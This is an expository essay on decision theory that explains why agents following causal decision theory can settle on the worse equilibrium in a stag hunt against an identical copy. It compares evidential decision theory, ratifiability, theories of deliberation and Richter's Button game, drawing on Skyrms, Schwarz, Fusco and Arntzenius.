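# Why causal decision theory can fail to coordinate with identical copies: the stag hunt against oneself

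## The stag hunt, the copy and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among the available acts. Its two standard forms, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), agree in most everyday cases. Under both, the agent picks the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The two theories can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. When an agent plays a game against a copy of itself, its own choice is excellent evidence of the copy's choice but has no effect on it.

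The stag hunt against a copy is a simple game of this kind. Two copies can end up with an outcome that both like less than another, without either making a mistake by the standard of CDT. This is all the stranger because the better outcome also meets that standard.

### The game

Suppose that you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, with no way to send a message. Each of you must choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Bringing down a stag takes two, and if you both go after it you each get a share worth 4. A hare is worth 3, and anyone can catch one alone. Whoever hunts stag alone comes home with 0. Each of you cares only about your own payoff, and each of you knows all of this, including the fact that the other is a copy. Your payoff comes first in each cell:

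| | Copy hunts stag | Copy hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The numbers come from *The Stag Hunt* (2001) by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who used them for a game between two ordinary hunters. He traced the story to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a man who should be waiting for a deer runs off after a passing hare. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat together, where one man's effort is wasted if the other stops.

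An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each decision point, from which no single decision point gains by deviating alone. A decision point is an occasion on which an agent has to choose, and here there are two, one in each room. If both players hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Neither player gains by switching in either case, so both are equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching to hare, so neither of those two cells is an equilibrium. There is a third equilibrium in which both players randomise, but it is unstable, because a slight change in what either player expects of the other makes it better for that player to choose stag or hare outright.

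Both players prefer the stag outcome, but hare is safer. It yields 3 whatever the other player does, while stag yields 4 if the other also chooses stag and nothing otherwise. Games like this, with one stable outcome that is better for both players and another that is safer for each, are called stag hunts. Skyrms sees trust as the obstacle to the better outcome, because a hunter needs some confidence that the other will stay at his post. That sounds right for strangers, but it is much less clear what it would mean to distrust someone who is certain to do whatever you do.

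The prisoner's dilemma is the better-known game of this kind. Each player may cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2007) compares the two games in tables that differ only in the payoff for defecting on a partner who cooperates. The same change turns the stag hunt in the table above into a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for hunting hare while the other hunts stag rises from 3 to 5, hare beats stag in both columns (5 against 4, and 3 against 0), leaving the hare outcome as the only equilibrium.

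Skyrms illustrates the difference with Hume's boat. Two men who sit side by side with one oar each are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if they instead sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and are very tired. Each would then rather not row, whether or not the other does, even though both would rather cross the lake than spend the night on the shore.

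### Causal and evidential choice

CDT has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out at length. The handiest for this game is David Lewis's, from 1981:

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K)\,u(a,K)$$

$a$ is an act, and $u(a,K)$ is the value of the outcome if the agent does $a$ while $K$ holds. Each $K$ is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Only two dependency hypotheses matter in the stag hunt. In one, the copy hunts stag, and you would get 4 by hunting stag or 3 by hunting hare. In the other, the copy hunts hare, and you would get 0 by hunting stag or 3 by hunting hare. Your act doesn't causally affect which hypothesis is true, so $P(K)$, your probability that $K$ holds, is the same for both acts.

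*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes the same calculation with a graph whose arrows represent causes. To evaluate an act, you cut every arrow that leads into your choice, set the choice to that act and follow the effects forward. No arrow runs from your choice to the copy's, so the copy's choice doesn't change.

EDT differs in one term. The agent weights each $K$ by its probability given the act:

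$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K \mid a)\,u(a,K)$$

The sum measures how good the news would be if you learned that you were going to do $a$. An exact copy does what you do, so the probability that it hunts stag is 1 given that you hunt stag, and 0 given that you hunt hare. Stag therefore scores 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4. Hare scores 3 whatever the probabilities, so an agent who follows EDT hunts stag.

Skyrms's work on evolution shows which payoffs this calculation uses. In evolution, cooperators may meet each other more often than they would by chance. Skyrms points out that when the correlation is perfect, one should compare payoffs along the diagonal of the table, where the two players match. In the stag hunt, those payoffs are 4 and 3. Causal decision theory instead compares the payoffs within each column.

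Suppose an agent follows CDT, and let $p$ be the probability it assigns to its copy hunting stag. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4$p$ and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is better only if $p$ is greater than 3/4. CDT's formula doesn't determine $p$, so which option CDT recommends depends on what the agent believes about its copy.

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the stag hunt, an agent who follows CDT defects whatever it expects of its copy. Soares and Fallenstein work through an example with two identical deterministic agents, who get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2$p$ and defecting has an expected payoff of 2$p$ + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of $p$.

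Philosophers have argued about this verdict since the 1970s. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), which proposes a rival to both standard theories, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect and get $1,000 each. Defenders of CDT accept this result but deny that it is an objection, because each twin got $1,000 more by defecting than they would have by cooperating, given what the other did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the other twin will cooperate but does not cause them to.

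The same defence applies in Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that first led philosophers to distinguish the two theories. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. A follower of CDT takes both, because the contents are already settled and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later Lewis, noticed that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each twin.

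The stag hunt differs from Newcomb's problem in that neither act is better whatever the copy does. In Newcomb's problem one act is better in every state of the world, even though choosing it is evidence of a worse outcome, and a causal theorist can defend the choice on that ground. If two copies hunt hare, nobody can defend the result by saying that hare would have paid more whatever the copy did, because it would have paid less against a copy that hunted stag. Someone who accepts CDT's answer to the prisoner's dilemma may still find this case awkward.

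### Kinds of copy

Here, a copy of an agent is another agent with the same decision procedure, the same beliefs and the same kind of goals. An exact copy also receives the same inputs, so it acts identically.

Schwarz (2008), in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, considers perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings in a deterministic universe, who know for certain that they are duplicates. They must choose alike, so only two of the four outcomes in the stag hunt can occur. Schwarz notes that to ask what would have happened if one player had chosen differently is to imagine a small miracle in that player's brain, and that there is no reason to imagine a second miracle in the other's. The causal reasoner therefore weighs a mismatched outcome, in which a player hunts stag alone and gets 0, while being sure that it will never happen. Schwarz leaves open whether a choice can legitimately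 be justified this way. A commenter on his post observed that tossing a coin would not make exact duplicates choose differently, since both coins would land the same way.

A copy may act differently from you if it receives a different input. If your door is marked 1 and the copy's is marked 2, and each of you sees your own number, you still run the same procedure, but it may choose one act for input 1 and another for input 2. This can help in Schwarz's own game, where the players get 2 each if they choose differently and 0 or 1 each if they match. Numbered doors would let the players get 2 each, which exact duplicates can never do, if their procedure picks the first option in room 1 and the second in room 2. In the stag hunt the numbers don't help, and because of them you can no longer infer what the copy does just from the fact that it is a copy.

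A near-copy resembles you closely enough that its choice usually matches yours. Any real cases are surely of this kind. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which your partner is 80% likely to choose as you do. If you stay silent, you get one year in prison if your partner is also silent and eight if your partner confesses. If you confess, you get no years if your partner is silent and five if your partner also confesses. The expected sentence is 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 if you confess, so a follower of EDT stays silent. Soares and Fallenstein likewise think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent whose choice matches yours 90% of the time.

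The stag hunt requires a more reliable copy. If a near-copy matches your choice 90% of the time, stag has an expected payoff of 3.6 under EDT, compared with 3 for hare. At 80%, stag's expected payoff is 3.2, and at 70% it is 2.8, so EDT favours hare. With these payoffs, EDT favours stag only if the copy matches you more than 75% of the time.

Copies can have "the same kind of goals" in two different ways. In the game described above, each of you wants your own payoff, so your goals are alike but concern different people. In a shared-goal game, all players assign the same value to any given outcome. For instance, you and the copy might both care only about the total catch, which is 8 if you both hunt stag, 6 if you both hunt hare, and 3 if you each hunt a different animal.

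A shared goal of maximizing the total payoff solves the prisoner's dilemma but not the stag hunt. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 4 if both copies cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, both equilibria remain. The total is 8 if both hunt stag and 6 if both hunt hare, and in either case it falls to 3 if only one copy switches. Selfishness therefore can't fully explain why two copies stay at the hare outcome.

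### Acts and policies

A local procedure evaluates a single act at a single decision point while holding fixed the agent's other acts and those of its copies. CDT, as applied in each room, is a local procedure. EDT also evaluates one act at a time, but it is not local because it lets the copy's act vary with the agent's.

An alternative to evaluating acts is to evaluate policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation the agent might make. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that is best from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet observed anything. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) compares this standard with CDT and EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the standard gives the same recommendation as EDT. Updateless decision theory, a family of proposals that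 began outside academic philosophy, bases the agent's choice on this standard.

If the doors are numbered and we ignore randomised choices, the stag hunt has four policies, one for each cell of the table. Take the policy "hare in room 1, hare in room 2". Changing the entry for just one room lowers that hunter's payoff by 3 and leaves the other's unchanged. Changing both entries raises each hunter's payoff by 1. An outcome like this is a self-coordination failure, meaning that a different shared policy would have been better for all the copies, but no copy could improve the outcome by changing its own act alone. When the rooms look exactly alike, the policy has only one entry, so any change to it changes both acts. A local procedure still evaluates the change as if it happened in only one room.

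## How causal reasoning can settle on hare

Under CDT, the agent should hunt hare unless $p$, its probability that the copy will hunt stag, is above 3/4. With a stranger, the agent might base $p$ on the stranger's reputation or on how people usually play such games. An agent facing an exact copy has better evidence in its own inclinations.

### A belief that confirms itself

Let $s$ be the probability that the agent gives to its own hunting stag. The copy is certain to match it, so

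$$p = 1 \times s + 0 \times (1 - s) = s$$

Your copy is identical to you, so your probability $p$ that it will hunt stag must equal your probability $s$ that you will. Stag's expected payoff of 4$p$ is therefore 4$s$, and stag looks better the more you expect to hunt it. Philosophers call this decision dependence, because what you ought to do depends on what you expect to do.

If you start with no idea either way, $s$ is 1/2. Stag is worth 2 and hare 3, so you lean towards hare. But your leaning is evidence about the copy, which must be leaning the same way. If $s$ falls to 0.4, $p$ falls with it, and stag is worth only 1.6. This strengthens the case for hare, so you lean further towards it. Stag then loses more value, and you end up certain that you will hunt hare.

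How quickly this happens depends on how far you shift at each step. One simple rule multiplies the probability of each act by its current value, then divides by the average of the two values, weighted by how likely you are to do each act. From a start of 1/2 it gives these figures:

| Round | Probability of stag | Value of stag | Value of hare | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.50 |
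| 1 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 3 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 3 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 3 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3 | 2.95 |

One more round lowers the probability of stag to below 0.001. Your only new evidence throughout is your own change of mind.

Your copy has gone through the same rounds of reasoning in the other room. You correctly believe that it will hunt hare. You also believe that you would have got nothing if you had hunted stag, and by causal standards that is correct too. Neither of you has a false belief or has made an arithmetic error, yet each of you gets 3 when you could both have got 4 by hunting stag.

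If you start at 0.8 instead, stag is worth 3.2 and you lean towards it. This makes the copy more likely to hunt stag too, and you end up certain of stag. The same happens from any starting point above 3/4, while any below it leads to hare. CDT therefore permits the better outcome, but whether two copies reach it depends on what they initially happened to believe.

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) describes a case with nearly the same structure, but with a predictor in place of the copy. You live in Hoboken and can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Causal decision theory recommends going only if you think you are more than 40% likely to go. If you start out thinking you are 25% likely to go, you calculate that going is worth $3.75 and staying is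 worth $7.50, so you stay and collect $10 instead of $15.

Fusco uses habit to explain why someone might start at 25% despite knowing where the larger sum might be. For years, an old roommate has been leaving you $10 a month at a doughnut shop in Hoboken, and you have always gone there to collect it. You learn only today that she would have left $15 in Secaucus if she had expected you there. Your past gives you good reason to think she expected you in Hoboken again. A hunter who has always hunted hares is in much the same position when it learns that the other hunter is a copy.

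An agent with no habits to go on might ask what a rational agent would do, since its copy is equally rational, but this question has two self-consistent answers and CDT gives no way to choose between them. If rational agents hunt stag in this game, the copy will hunt stag, so stag is best. The same reasoning supports hare if rational agents hunt hare.

One could also deny that the agent's leaning is evidence about the copy. Schwarz mentions philosophers who think that deliberating agents should treat their own acts as evidentially independent of the past. On that view, even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If you likewise treated your act as independent of the copy's, the feedback would stop and $p$ would keep its starting value. If that value were 1/2, you would still hunt hare, and EDT would now recommend it too.

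### Both acts are ratifiable

An act is ratifiable if it still maximises causal expected utility once the agent is sure of choosing it. Schwarz assumes in his posts on decision theory that defenders of CDT should count an act as permissible only if it is ratifiable. This condition is attractive because an agent who chooses an unratifiable act has a reason to change its mind as soon as it has decided.

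Both stag and hare pass the test in the hunt against a copy. If you are sure that you will hunt stag, you are sure that the copy will too, so you expect 4 from stag and 3 from hare. If you are sure that you will hunt hare, you expect the copy to do the same, which leaves you with 0 from stag and 3 from hare.

Ratifiability rules out more acts in other games. Only defection is ratifiable in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In a case that Gibbard and Harper made famous, no act is ratifiable. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has an appointment in one of them, fixed weeks ago by an excellent prediction of where the man will go. The surer he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Games in which copies do better by choosing differently from each other have the same instability. Fusco calls such cases "nasty", and calls cases "nice" when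 each option, once chosen, looks better than the alternative. The stag hunt against a copy is a nice case in this sense, though an agent in it may still settle on hare.

The third equilibrium lies between the two ratifiable acts, at a probability of stag of exactly 3/4, where both acts are worth 3. It is unstable. At 0.76, stag is worth 3.04 and an agent drifts up towards certainty of stag, while at 0.74 it is worth 2.96 and the agent drifts down to hare. An agent would have to start at exactly 3/4 to stay there, and it would expect an average of only 3, the same as from hunting hare.

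The result is much the same for imperfect copies. Suppose the copy matches your act with probability $r$, whichever act you choose. Stag is ratifiable if $4r$ is at least 3, so the copy must match you at least 75% of the time, which is also the threshold for EDT. Hare is ratifiable if the copy matches you at least 25% of the time. So whenever the copy is reliable enough for EDT to recommend stag, CDT permits both acts. An agent facing a 90% copy must also start out more confident that it will hunt stag than an agent facing a perfect copy. If it thinks it will hunt stag with probability $s$, it expects the copy to do so with probability $0.1 + 0.8s$, so stag looks better only if $s$ is more than about 81%.

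### Copies that want the same total

Both equilibria remain when the copies value only the total catch of 8, 6 or 3, but the shared goal changes which starting beliefs lead to hare. The two acts are then worth

$$\text{stag: } 8p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 5p$$

$$\text{hare: } 3p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 3p$$

If the copies care about their total payoff, stag is better when the probability $p$ that the other copy hunts stag is greater than 3/8. If they start at $p = 1/2$, stag is worth 5.5 and hare is worth 4.5, so they hunt stag, whereas selfish copies would hunt hare. But if they start at $p = 1/4$, stag is worth 4.25 and hare is worth 5.25. Each copy leans towards hare and, as before, becomes more confident that the other will hunt hare too. Hare is still ratifiable, because the total would fall if only one copy switched to stag.

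The threshold falls because copies who value the total count a gain that selfish copies ignore. If the copy hunts stag, switching from hare to stag raises your own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 5, because the copy no longer goes home with nothing. If the copy hunts hare, the switch lowers both your payoff and the total by 3. In general, if a hare is worth $h$ and a share of the stag is worth 4, the threshold is $h$/4 for selfish copies and $h$/8 for copies who value the total. Since $h$ is less than 4 in any stag hunt, the second threshold is below 1/2, so copies who value the total always reach stag from an even start in this family of games. They can still end up hunting hare if they start out pessimistic enough.

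Copies who share a goal can settle on hare because they are too much alike. Suppose that they match only 60% of the time. An agent who is sure that it will hunt hare then gives the copy a 40% chance of hunting stag, which makes stag worth 5 and hare 4.8. Hare therefore isn't ratifiable, and the agent hunts stag wherever its deliberation started. The same holds for any copy that matches between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time. With a more reliable copy, an agent who expects to hunt hare can be confident that it would be alone if it hunted stag, so hare becomes ratifiable again.

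### Why CDT holds the copy's act fixed

Selfish exact copies hunt hare only because they give weight to outcomes where one copy hunts stag and the other hunts hare, which they know will never happen. If they ignored those outcomes, they would be comparing a payoff of 4 when both hunt stag with a payoff of 3 when both hunt hare.

CDT keeps these outcomes in because of how it handles supposition. Fusco illustrates this with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer, and that second fact is the one that should matter when you are deciding whether to buy. Causal theorists therefore evaluate acts using imaging, which shifts probabilities only to reflect what an act would bring about, rather than asking what you would believe if you learned that you had done it. When you are certain that some fact is causally independent of your act,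 imaging leaves its probability unchanged.

If you are 60% likely to hunt stag, the probability that the copy hunts hare is 0 conditional on your hunting stag, but still 40% under imaging. So when you evaluate stag, you assign 40% probability to a combination of acts you otherwise regard as impossible.

For duplicates in a deterministic world, this requires a particular view of what would have happened if you had acted differently. Fusco discusses a puzzle from Cian Dorr about someone who didn't blink a moment ago. If the world is deterministic and this person had blinked, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, and both answers sound strange. The answer affects what your copy would have done. Suppose you both hunted hare. If your hunting stag would have meant a different past, and the two of you would still have been duplicates, then the copy would have hunted stag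 too. If it would have meant a small breach of the laws, the breach can be confined to your brain, and the copy would still have hunted hare. The small miracle that Schwarz imagines is a breach of this kind.

Fusco doubts that a causal theorist needs to solve Dorr's puzzle before giving advice. In a version of the New Jersey case where you are certain that the predictor used the true deterministic laws, it is enough for CDT that the prediction would have been the same whatever you did. This seems right about what the theory needs, but someone who thinks the copy would have changed along with you will say that this assumption is the point in dispute.

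Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* builds the separation into a different account, meant to handle the cases that favour EDT as well as those that favour CDT. On this account, the value of an option is the chance of a good outcome at possible worlds where you choose it and everything your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. Your decision doesn't affect the copy's act, so if the copy in fact hunts hare, you hunt stag alone in every world used to evaluate stag.

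Schwarz considers avoiding this result by looking only at worlds that the agent thinks might be actual. An agent who is sure that it faces an exact copy would then compare 4 for stag with 3 for hare, and hunt stag. But the same restriction makes copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and makes an agent take only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is certain to be right, so a causal theorist who adopted it would give up the theory's best-known verdicts. The restriction also works only for perfect copies. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of a mismatch, the worlds that the agent thinks might be actual include some where it hunts stag alone, and imaging can give them as much weight as before. It would be strange if removing such a small chance completely changed the right way to treat a copy.

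Causal theorists also have a positive argument for holding your copy's act fixed, but it is less helpful in the stag hunt than in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz presents it with an imaginary friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she sees there, she would advise you to take both boxes. You should do what a better-informed friend would advise, so you should take both boxes even without her. In the stag hunt, a friend who had seen which animal your copy is hunting would tell you to hunt the same one, so you can't know her advice unless you know what the copy does. The argument gives you a reason to treat the copy's act as settled, but not to expect the copy to hunt hare.

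### Theories of deliberation

Because CDT's verdict changes as the agent deliberates, several philosophers have built deliberation into the theory. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, was motivated by a case from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to press it, but not if he would die, and he is nearly sure he isn't a psychopath. Under ordinary CDT, he should press. But once he is sure he will, he has strong evidence that he is a psychopath, and he wants to reverse his decision. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision.

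His solution is for Johnny to change his mind gradually. Johnny becomes slightly more confident that he will press, revises his opinion of himself, recalculates, and repeats this until the calculation gives him no reason to change. In the stag hunt, this process led from 1/2 to hare. A hare hunter also passes Arntzenius's test. It may wish that both copies had hunted stag, but it doesn't regret its own act, because it thinks it would have got nothing by hunting stag.

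Arntzenius took the process from work Skyrms published in 1990. As Fusco describes it, the agent calculates the value of the "status quo", the average value of the available acts weighted by how likely the agent now is to do each. The agent then raises the probability of acts better than this average and lowers the probability of acts worse than it. In the stag hunt, an agent who starts with a 1/2 probability of choosing stag ends up choosing hare under any rule of this kind that moves in small enough steps, because stag stays below the average as its probability falls.

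Fusco says that Skyrms's agents seek the "local good", in the way that a climber who only ever walks uphill may end up on a low hill. In the stag hunt they do something odder. The value of the status quo for a selfish agent is

$$4s^2 - 3s + 3$$

which is lowest when $s$ is 3/8. An agent at 1/2 would raise it immediately by leaning towards stag. At 0.6, for instance, it is 2.64 instead of 2.5. But the agent compares the two acts while holding its belief about the copy fixed, so it leans the other way, and the value drops to about 2.44 before it starts to rise. It has to go down through the valley to reach the lower hill. With a shared goal the formula doubles to 8$s$² − 6$s$ + 6, and its lowest point is still at 3/8, which is now also the threshold between the two acts. These agents really do walk uphill all the way, and those who start below 3/8 still arrive at hare.

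On Fusco's version of CDT, whatever credences the agent starts with, it may choose any act that is at least as good as the others as the act's probability approaches 1. These are the ratifiable acts. The agent can become more confident that it will perform an act by resolving to do it. A hunter who starts with credence 1/2 in hunting stag may therefore resolve to hunt stag even though hare looks better at the time. Once it is nearly certain that it will hunt stag, it will also think that stag is best. Fusco points out that her theory permits the better choice in the New Jersey case but does not require it. The same is true in the stag hunt, so the agent may also resolve to hunt hare.

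Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively defends another version, proposed by James Joyce. Plommer objects that Arntzenius's approach depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly in many of the cases it was meant for. The objection concerns mixed decisions, in which the agent ends up with some probability of doing each act. These matter for someone like Johnny, who can't settle on either act, but a stag hunter can settle on stag or on hare. According to Plommer, Joyce's proposal produces a similar process of deliberation. If the agent's confidence moves towards whichever act currently looks better, deliberation that starts at 1/2 leads to hare in Joyce's version too.

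Only Arntzenius adds a requirement that forces stag. He notices that a deliberating agent could end up in an equilibrium with lower utility than another, and thinks this "a bit unfortunate for an ideally rational person". He therefore stops treating deliberation as a real process with a starting point. He suggests instead that an ideally rational person is always already in an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has higher utility. In the stag hunt against a copy, only certainty of stag meets this requirement, because it has a value of 4, while certainty of hare and the balance at 3/4 each have a value of 3.

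This extra rule doesn't follow from the causal comparison of acts. An agent at the hare equilibrium calculates that stag is worth 0. It calculates a value of 4 only by moving to an equilibrium where the copy hunts stag too. A causal theorist may or may not be entitled to such a rule.

Arntzenius doesn't rely on the rule when he later derives ordinary game theory from his account. There he assumes that all players start with the same beliefs about everyone's acts, regard those acts as uncorrelated, and know how the others revise their beliefs. The players then reach an equilibrium that depends on their starting beliefs. Two stag hunters who started at 1/2 would each work out that the other was becoming less inclined to hunt stag, and both would hunt hare without treating their own choice as evidence of the other's.

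## Other games against a copy: Richter's button and the three pilots

Two copies in a stag hunt can settle on either act, because each act looks best to an agent who is sure of doing it. In other games against a copy, neither act looks best once the agent is sure of doing it. The philosopher Reed Richter described one such game, Button, in papers from the mid-1980s. Schwarz restated it in euros in *Ah, sh, push it!*, after posting a similar puzzle of his own.

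You and another person, X, are in separate rooms, and each of you has ten minutes in which to push a button or leave it alone. You and X always receive the same amount:

| | X pushes | X doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **You push** | 10 | 100 |
| **You don't push** | 100 | −1000 |

If X is a stranger, you both want exactly one of you to push, but you have no way to agree on who. Schwarz guesses that most people would push, since pushing guarantees them at least 10 euros.

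Now suppose that X is an exact copy of you in an identical room, and that the universe is deterministic. Either you both push and get 10 each, or neither of you does and you lose 1000 each, so you can't get the payoff of 100. Under EDT you should push, since gaining 10 is better than losing 1000. Schwarz thinks it would be crazy not to. He wrote about an earlier puzzle of his own that his intuition for the corresponding act was stronger than his intuition for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even with a perfectly reliable predictor.

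CDT gives a less helpful answer. If you are sure that you will push, you are sure that X will too, so you expect 10 euros from pushing and 100 from not pushing. If you are sure that you won't push, you expect to gain 100 by pushing and lose 1000 by not pushing. Neither act is ratifiable, just as neither city was for the man with an appointment with Death. But an agent who pushes thinks it has missed out on only 90 euros, while one who doesn't push thinks it has missed out on 1100.

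### The point of indifference

Let $p$ be your probability that X will push. By causal standards, the two acts are worth

$$\text{push: } 10p + 100(1-p) = 100 - 90p$$

$$\text{don't push: } 100p - 1000(1-p) = 1100p - 1000$$

These are equal when $p$ is 110/119, or about 0.924 (Schwarz gives 0.925). Since X is a copy, $p$ is also your probability that you will push the button.

Deliberation in Button leads towards the balance point of 110/119. If you start with a 1/2 probability of pushing, pushing is worth 55 and not pushing is worth −450, so you lean towards pushing. At 0.9 the values are 19 and −10, and you lean further. At 0.95 pushing is worth only 14.50 and not pushing is worth 45, so you lean back. An agent who changes its mind in small enough steps therefore comes to rest at the balance point, whereas in the stag hunt an agent slightly off the balance point of 3/4 drifts away from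 it.

At that point both acts have an expected payoff of 16.8, compared with the 10 that two copies get by pushing. But an undecided agent still has to act when the ten minutes run out. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz discusses two views of what happens then. On one, being undecided just means being unsure what you will do. On the other, which he has adopted in his own work, some chancy process below conscious reasoning picks the act. On this view, the agent fully controls how undecided it is, but it controls which act it performs only by setting the odds.

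What the copies get depends on whether this process can come out differently in the two rooms. The table shows what happens if each copy pushes with probability 110/119:

| | Both push | Exactly one pushes | Neither pushes | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent choices** | 85.4% | 14.0% | 0.6% | 16.8 |
| **Matching choices** | 92.4% | 0% | 7.6% | −66.4 |

If the choices are independent, the copies sometimes win 100 and very rarely lose 1000. If the choices always match, the copies never win 100, and the chance that neither pushes is about thirteen times as high. Copies whose choices always match would do much better to push for certain. Exact duplicates in a deterministic universe are in this position, because whatever happens in one brain also happens in the other.

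For copies who can randomise independently, 16.8 is the most that any shared policy can give them when their rooms look alike. If both push with probability $q$, each expects

$$10q^2 + 200q(1-q) - 1000(1-q)^2 = -1190q^2 + 2200q - 1000$$

which is highest when $q$ is 110/119. This is the same number as before because the copies always receive equal payoffs. A tiny change in the shared policy slightly changes both copies' odds, and its effect on the payoff is twice the effect of changing one copy's odds alone. If one effect is zero, so is the other. CDT therefore does as well here as a theory that chooses whole policies. Only numbered doors would allow more, since the copies could then push in room 1 but not in room 2 and get 100 each.

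Even a small correlation between the copies' random choices makes this randomisation a bad idea. Suppose the two choices share a single random source in some fraction of cases and are independent in the rest. The expected payoff falls from 16.8 by 0.83 for every percentage point of sharing, so once the shared fraction is above about 8%, the copies would do better to push with certainty.

Matching has the opposite effect in the stag hunt. Two copies at the balance point of 3/4 average 3 each if they randomise independently, but 3.75 each if their choices always match, because then neither hunts stag alone.

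### Indecision when the choices match

When the copies' choices always match, it isn't clear that CDT lets an agent stay undecided. Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, considers a similar question about a case by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. You have an appointment with Death, but you can pay a small fee to let a coin decide which of two cities you go to, and Death can't predict the coin. Ahmed argues that CDT wrongly tells you not to pay. If you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, going straight to one gives you the same even chance of survival as the coin does, without the fee.

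According to Schwarz, this depends on whether Death can predict how your indecision will be resolved. If he can't, staying undecided is as good as tossing the coin, and it's free. If he can, staying undecided means certain death. Yet by causal standards, going straight to either city still offers an even chance of survival, so both cities look better than staying undecided. Schwarz concludes that neither indecision nor anything else is an equilibrium in this case.

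Button against an exact duplicate works the same way. An agent who is undecided at 110/119 can work out that its indecision is worth −66.4, while each of the two acts seems to be worth 16.8. In general, if you will push with probability $s$ and X is certain to match you, your present state is worth $1010s - 1000$. Pushing seems to be worth $100 - 90s$, which is more than your present state is worth unless you are certain to push. If you are certain to push, not pushing looks better. So an agent who takes the matching into account in this way has no equilibrium.

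Schwarz finds this a little awkward, but thinks decision theory might have nothing to recommend in such cases. He also suggests that it might rank the states that aren't equilibria by how good it is to be in them. On that ranking, the best state in Button is being certain of pushing, which is worth 10. This gives the answer that seemed obvious from the start, but only because the value of the agent's state includes the copy's matching act. CDT leaves that match out when it evaluates a single act.

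### Richter and Schwarz on whether pushing is rational

A second version of Button is a problem for EDT too. In this version, X is ideally rational and certain that you are as well, but need not be a copy of you. Suppose that rationality permits not pushing. Then for all you know X won't push, and if the chance of that is more than 9/119, or about 7.6%, you ought to push. This suggests that pushing is the only rational act. But in that case you can be certain that X will push, and you would get 100 by not pushing. Not pushing would then be irrational, yet guaranteed to get you more than pushing by both evidential and causal standards.

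Richter was willing to accept a conclusion of this kind. In *Rationality, group choice and expected utility*, Richter (1985) denies that one act must be more rational than another whenever the agent knows it would be better off doing the first. He uses this to resolve the prisoner's dilemma and other puzzles about group choice. In his dissertation of the same year, *Rational Choice and Expected Utility*, he also blames mistakes about Newcomb's problem on a failure to see this point.

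Schwarz thinks the conclusion is absurd. He takes a practically rational act to be one that maximises expected payoff, so an irrational act can't have the higher expected payoff. He thinks the argument goes wrong early on. Even if rationality permits X not to push, you might be certain that X will push. That certainty may be unreasonable, but the fault would be in your beliefs, and given those beliefs you would be right not to push.

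Schwarz uses this to explain why not pushing seems crazy. Someone who doesn't push either fails to maximise expected payoff or has what he calls "strange beliefs": too much confidence that X will push. These beliefs are especially strange when X is a duplicate, because you would be confident that X will push even though you are about not to push. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to Richard Jeffrey, William Harper and others, that all acts are equally rational in an unstable problem.

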